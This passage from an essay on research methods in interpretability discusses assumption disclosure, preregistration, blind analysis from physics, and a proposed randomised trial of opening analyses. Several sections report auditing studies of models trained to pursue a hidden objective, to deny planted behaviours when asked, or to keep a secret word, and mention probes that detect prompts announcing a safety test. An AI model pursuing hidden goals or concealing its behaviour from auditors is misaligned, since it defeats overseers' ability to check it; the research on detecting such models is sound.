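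In *Position*, Lin and Liu want researchers to disclose more in the original paper. The abstract should state whether the paper makes a causal claim and, if so, what strategy supports it. The main text should list the assumptions behind the claim and explain how the conclusions would change if one failed. For each core assumption, it should also give a test, a sensitivity analysis or a result that would refute it. None of the ten papers in their first audit had a section for such assumptions. Their second audit, of 30 papers, found none either, but the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could hardly have found one. The two coders' judgments of how fully each paper disclosed its assumptions also matched for only 57% of the papers.

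For Redwood's circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit covers every pathway for the behaviour, that patching does not activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures what matters about the behaviour. Writing down the last assumption might prompt someone to ask about pronouns and articles, so disclosure could widen the search as well as qualify the claim. But researchers can disclose only the assumptions they notice, and habits are easy to overlook. Lin and Liu also expect some authors to fill the section with stock phrases. Evidence from economics suggests that this is a serious risk, since preregistration without a detailed plan had no detectable benefit there.

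### Freedom to explore

Many researchers would object that interpretability is too young for preregistration. Much of what the field knows came from people following up odd results that no plan would have included, such as the neuron that led Nanda to the relative labels in Othello-GPT. Psychologists similarly worried that preregistration would make papers dull and leave no room for discovery.

Preregistration still allows exploration. *Not One Belief* continued after both of its hypotheses had failed, and its plan only required it to label the later analyses as exploratory. In a comparison by van den Akker and colleagues, preregistered psychology studies did not take longer to get through review and received slightly more citations, although researchers who choose to preregister may differ in other ways. Lan and colleagues answer the objection that it is too early for standards by arguing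 that early drafts will reveal where people disagree, and that the field will be harder to organise once it has grown. They want guidelines to be minimal and open to revision.

The objection is still strong against preregistering every small study. Writing and reviewing a plan can take longer than the experiment, so plans make most sense for claims that other people will rely on, such as a claim that a model has no mechanism for deceiving its users. The objection is also strong against standards that recommend particular tools. Lan and colleagues' draft audit gives the logit difference, rather than raw probability, as its example of a metric that fits the hypothesis. That is good advice for studying how a model chooses between two names, but as a general rule it would discourage researchers from using metrics that could reveal how the model decides to use a name at all.

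## Blinded protocols and planted mechanisms

Unlike preregistration, analysis blinding lets researchers work with the data while they choose their analysis, but it hides or alters whatever would reveal the answer until they have chosen it. In interpretability, blinding could stop researchers from adjusting an analysis until it supports the mechanism they expect. It is harder to test whether blinding would also help them find the right mechanism, because the organisers need to know the answer. One way to know it is to plant a mechanism in the network.

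### How physicists hide the answer

*Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* (Klein and Roodman, 2005) begins with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to add numbers by pawing the ground. In 1907, a psychologist arranged a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer answer. He had been responding to unconscious cues from the people around him.

Physicists can also bias a measurement without realizing it. Suppose an experiment records 2,500 events, none of them a real signal, and applies ten filters that each keep 90%. About 872 events should remain, give or take 30. If the researchers adjust the filters while watching the result, and each filter ends up keeping 1% more events than it should, about 91 extra events remain. That is three times the random variation and could look like a discovery. Researchers can also bias a result by looking for errors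 only until it matches the accepted value.

Klein and Roodman compared about 80 past measurements in particle physics with the averages published at the time and with the modern values. The measurements clustered closer to the old averages. This could be a sign of bias, but they point out that a flaw in a shared technique could have had the same effect.

The KTeV experiment, which measured a tiny difference between the behaviour of matter and antimatter, used a hidden offset. Its software displayed

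hidden value = s × true value + C

where s was either 1 or −1 and C was a random constant, both unknown to the researchers. The constant hid the size of the result, and s hid whether a change to the analysis had moved it up or down. The team had to reveal s early to assess some of its errors, but it unblinded the result only a week before announcing it.

Other experiments hide the part of the data where a signal would appear until the filters are final. The Sudbury Neutrino Observatory, which counted neutrinos from the sun, mixed an unknown number of events from another source into its data and held back an unknown share of all events. Stanford News (2015) reports that the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter have called for wider use of blind analysis in other sciences.

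Blinding removes only the bias that comes from knowing the result. Klein and Roodman stress that it does not correct a flawed instrument or approach, and they take seriously the objection that it can hide something unexpected. The physicist Burt Richter told them about a search for a rare particle decay. An earlier experiment had put the decay's frequency at no more than about one in a million, so his team concentrated on removing background events. When he heard that another laboratory had seen the decay at about one in ten thousand, he changed a setting and found a signal he could have seen on the first day. His team's expectation had narrowed the search, and hiding the signal region would not have helped. Klein and Roodman note that leaving part of the data open to full exploration would have revealed such a large signal.

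### Blinding compared with preregistration

Sarafoglou, Hoogeveen and Wagenmakers (2023), in *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project*, compared the two methods. In their study, 120 teams used a survey of 10,535 people in 24 countries to test whether religious people report higher well-being. The organisers randomly assigned 61 teams to preregister an analysis from a description of the data. The other 59 wrote their analysis using a blinded version of the data, where the organisers had shuffled the well-being scores among people in the same country. Shuffling preserved each country's average and any outliers but destroyed the relationship between religiosity and well-being. All teams then received the real data.

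An earlier version of the study, *Preregistration vs. Analysis Blinding in the MARP*, gives detailed results:

| | Preregistration | Blinding |
|---|---|---|
| Teams that departed from their plan | 24 of 61 (39%) | 10 of 59 (17%) |
| Teams that changed which data to exclude | 10 | 1 |
| Teams that changed how to measure an explanatory variable | 8 | 1 |
| Average hours spent on the plan | 8.9 | 19.3 |
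| Average hours in total | 23.9 | 33.1 |
| Average effort, from 2 to 14 | 8.8 | 8.4 |
| Average frustration, from 2 to 14 | 6.0 | 6.0 |

The researchers measured the strength of the evidence with Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. The Bayes factor in favour of fewer departures under blinding was 71.40 in the published paper and 11.40 in the earlier version. Both exceed 10, the threshold the team had set in advance for strong evidence.

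The study by Sarafoglou and colleagues shows that blinding probably doesn't save time and may well take longer. They report strong evidence (a Bayes factor of 13.19) that both methods took about the same time, but this test compared equal time only with the hypothesis that blinding saves time. Blinding took longer on average, though a further test of whether it takes longer was inconclusive.

Blinded teams probably departed from their plans less often because they could see problems such as outliers before committing to a plan. That would be useful in interpretability, where researchers often cannot foresee what a network's activations will look like. But the teams reported their own departures, and no group worked without either safeguard. The study also did not measure whether blinding led to more accurate conclusions or made teams consider more explanations.

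Researchers can combine preregistration and blinding, as Sarafoglou and colleagues did. They preregistered their own analysis, then checked it on blinded data and decided to log-transform the working hours because a few teams had reported very high values.

### What to hide in an interpretability study

Blinding takes at least two people. *Flexible Yet Fair*, a post on the statistics blog Bayesian Spectacles, calls them the data manager, who blinds the data, and the analyst, who designs the analysis. In interpretability, the manager would also have to control access to the network, because an analyst with the model and the prompts could undo most blinding within minutes. The manager could hide several things:

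| What the manager hides | Bias this reduces | Bias this leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Which label belongs to which prompt | Adjusting layers, probes and thresholds until the expected result appears | A poor choice of labels |
| Which results come from an untrained network | Seeing a mechanism in noise | Overlooking real mechanisms that the analysis cannot detect |
| The names and positions of components | Expecting what published circuits contain | Studying only the components that the first analysis selected |
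| Which method produced an explanation | Favouring one's own method | Preferring explanations that are simple or familiar |

Suppose a team is training a probe to detect whether a prompt announces a safety test. The manager gives them the activations with shuffled labels, so if the probe beats chance on new prompts, the analysis has a flaw. For example, a linear probe on GPT-2 Small's 768-dimensional activations can usually fit any labelling of 500 prompts. A team that mistakenly measured accuracy on its training prompts would get 100% even with shuffled labels, and would notice the error before it could mislead anyone. But shuffling would not have helped the first Othello-GPT team find that "mine" and "yours" were simpler labels than "black" and "white".

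A manager could also hide a circuit's faithfulness score with KTeV's formula. Suppose s is −1 and C is 1.40. If changing a setting raised the true score from 0.87 to 0.91, the team would see the score fall from 0.53 to 0.49. The team would learn that the setting matters, but not whether it makes the circuit look better. The manager would have to run the calculations, because otherwise the team could score the full network and an empty circuit, whose true scores are 1 and 0, and work out s and C.

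Mixing in an untrained network is like adding events to the data in the neutrino experiment. Klein and Roodman advise making false events as similar to real ones as possible. An untrained network may not be similar enough, because an experienced researcher could recognise its attention patterns. A network trained on a different task would probably be a better decoy. If analysts describe mechanisms for the real network's task as confidently in the decoy as in the real network, their descriptions are not good evidence of how the real network works.

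In *DECODE* (2026), experts checked automatically generated explanations of sparse-autoencoder features, and one of them read the name of each feature's cluster before looking at the texts that activated the feature. For a feature in the cluster "missing", this expert searched the texts for that idea, found few matches and marked the explanation as needing revision. The same happened with two other features. This is only one person and three features, but it shows how the first piece of information can determine what someone looks for next. However, hiding a head's name also hides its layer, which shows which other heads could have supplied its input. The manager could reveal the layers once the analyst has written a first explanation.

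Researchers already use blinded raters. To compare a new autoencoder design with the standard one, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) had people judge 342 features from two language models in random order, without knowing which design or layer each feature came from. A bug partly broke the blinding by separating one model's attention features from the rest. By contrast, in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the researchers rated their own features together and warned that such raters may be overconfident.

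*A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared ways of illustrating what a feature responds to, using four human and two AI raters who did not know which method had generated the images. Both groups gave the paper's own method the highest scores. The blinding makes this result more credible, but the raters judged whether the images had a clear common meaning, not whether the network uses that meaning.

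Raters who judge features one at a time can also miss problems that appear only in comparison. In one of *DECODE*'s examples, a feature was active on words such as "station" and "Stanford" but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each explanation was accurate on its own, and an expert saw that the boundary between the two features was arbitrary only after comparing them.

### Four teams and a hidden objective

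The closest thing to a many-analysts study in interpretability is a blind auditing game that Marks and colleagues organised in 2025. They trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective, which was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training. Three of the four teams asked to find the objective succeeded. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) notes that sparse autoencoders were one of several techniques in the game, and that teams identified the objective by inspecting active features.

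Unlike the football and immigration studies, the game had a known answer, but the teams had to identify the model's objective rather than the components that produced its behaviour. Four teams are also too few to test the effect of a starting point. Even if the one unsuccessful team had been the only one to begin with a certain technique, that overlap would occur by chance one time in four. A fair test would also need to give every team the same amount of time and the same access to the model.

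AI agents have made such games much easier to repeat. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) planted 14 behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation, across 56 models that do not admit to them when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with various tools. The most effective tools on these models used other language models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation, so an agent that began by looking at activations would not have started with one of the most effective tools.

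### Whether planted behaviours are realistic

Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, or training an existing model further on data about that behaviour alone. This may leave unusually clear traces. For example, researchers have trained models to give clues about a secret word without revealing it. An investigator can find the word by checking which concepts are active just before the model answers and picking one that the conversation never mentioned. A behaviour acquired in ordinary training might leave no such trace.

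Szablewski and colleagues examined how much the training method affects whether interpretability tools can detect a planted quirk. They planted three harmless quirks, including a preference for Italian food, in 61 small models using seven training methods. Within each group, they adjusted the training so that the models showed the quirk about equally often. How easily four interpretability tools could detect a quirk still varied widely, and the training methods that made detection easy differed between quirks, tools and base models. Changing the order of the training data made little difference for the one quirk they checked, so chance in training probably does not explain the variation.

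The quirks were often harder to find when the researchers had built them into the model's original training instead of adding them afterwards. They were also harder to find, on average, in models that had learned a quirk only by imitating another model's answers. One tool, an activation oracle, is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It identified the quirk in 41.1% of cases in directly trained models but in only 16.3% in models trained by imitation. An auditing game with only one kind of planted model could therefore mislead researchers about which tools work.

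The way researchers score a tool matters too. For activation oracles, an AI investigator that did not know the quirk read the tool's output and wrote a hypothesis, which a separate judge graded. For the logit lens, the team directly measured how much probability went to words related to the quirk. This second score shows whether a clue is present for someone who already knows the answer, but not whether someone without that knowledge would notice it, which is the relevant test of whether an opening analysis narrows a search.

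Planting a behaviour can also damage the rest of the model. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, tested 80 published models that follow a hidden rule, such as one about whether to buy a car. Their ordinary conversation scored 85.7% of the original model's score for quality, and their written reasoning was easy to distinguish from the original's. When the team retrained the models with a gentler method, the logit lens improved most on those that regained the most general ability.

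However, less damage did not always make a behaviour easier to find. Wang and colleagues trained medical models to be biased by a patient's race, gender or age, and had an AI auditor investigate 163 of them. Among models with the racial bias, a method related to the logit lens revealed more about the bias in those that kept more of their medical accuracy. Among models with the gender bias, it revealed less in those that kept more of their conversational ability. These are correlations, so something else about the training may explain them.

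Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. In one case, a model misread a short code snippet and gave the wrong range for a random number. The code's two inputs were named "max" and "min", although "max" was not the maximum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the errors from 26 in 30 answers to 1 in 30. The team collected many such cases and asked AI agents to predict whether a given change to the prompt would change the behaviour.

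Three tools that had helped investigators find planted behaviours, including activation oracles and sparse autoencoders, did not improve these predictions. Their output usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom connected them. One tool's output explicitly stated the cause in only 0.6% of the cases where the change mattered. Karvonen and colleagues think planted quirks are easier to find because they show up as something foreign to the prompt, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is usually already in the prompt.

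The agents could read activations but not change them, because intervening would have come close to running the experiment they had to predict. The result is therefore not evidence against activation patching. It does suggest that a first analysis that does well on planted behaviours can still be a poor way to start on natural ones.

### A trial of opening analyses

A randomised trial could test directly whether the first analysis narrows what researchers find. The following design is illustrative, and its success rates are assumptions.

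The organisers would plant a mechanism in which an early attention head detects a pattern and a later head uses that information to choose the answer. They could train only these two heads and freeze the rest of the network, because ordinary fine-tuning controls what the model does but not which components do it. They would then check that removing either head destroys the behaviour and that the early head passes information about the pattern to the later one.

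1. The organisers randomly assign each team to begin with direct logit attribution or with activation patching. They do not tell the teams what the trial is testing.
2. After two hours with the assigned analysis, every team can use any tool for the next two days.
3. Each team records all the explanations it is considering after two hours, after one day and at the end.
4. Judges who do not know the assignments decide whether the final explanation identifies both heads and the signal between them.

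Direct logit attribution would probably highlight the later head and miss the early one, whose effect is indirect. That alone would not show narrowing, since the teams could still find the early head by patching afterwards. If the attribution group catches up, its first analysis only delayed the discovery. The case for narrowing is much stronger if the group stays behind even after both groups have had time to run the same analyses, and if it also recorded fewer kinds of explanation.

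The organisers should also include a second network in which a single late head implements the whole mechanism. Both opening analyses should reveal this head, so a large difference between the groups on this network would suggest that something other than the early head's indirect effect is responsible. Each team would study both networks in random order. The organisers should plant each mechanism in several ways, because the training method greatly affected Szablewski and colleagues' results.

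The number of teams depends on the difference the organisers want to detect. Suppose 70% of teams succeed with one opening analysis and 30% with the other. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a standard formula for the number of teams per group is

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates and p̄ is their average. With 0.7 and 0.3, this gives 3.73/0.16, or 23.3, so the trial needs about 24 teams per group and 48 in total. A common correction for small samples raises this to 29 per group. If the true rates were 70% and 50%, the formula would give 93 per group, so a trial with 48 teams could easily miss a smaller but still important effect.

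Forty-eight teams would be twelve times as many as the auditing game had. The religion project recruited 120 teams, but they spent an average of about 24 to 33 hours each on a survey analysis that many researchers know how to do. Far fewer people can investigate a network's internals, and a team of three working for two days spends a combined 48 hours.

AI agents would be much cheaper. Karvonen and colleagues paid about $1 to $2 for each investigation, in which an agent ran 5 to 15 experiments with edited prompts. At $2 each, 48 investigations would cost $96 and 186 would cost $372, although finding a circuit would probably take more work. The organisers could also make sure an agent starts with the assigned analysis.

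Running one model 48 times would mainly show how the opening analysis affects that model, because all the runs would share its tendencies. The organisers could instead run six models eight times each, four times with each opening analysis. They could then compare the two analyses within each model and check whether the effect appears in all six. Even a consistent effect might not carry over to people, who may be more or less likely than an agent to abandon a first idea.

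A sensible compromise would be to run the trial with agents first and use the results to adjust the difficulty and time limit for people. If nearly every agent finds the mechanism, or nearly none does, the organisers can change the task before asking 48 human teams to spend two days on it.
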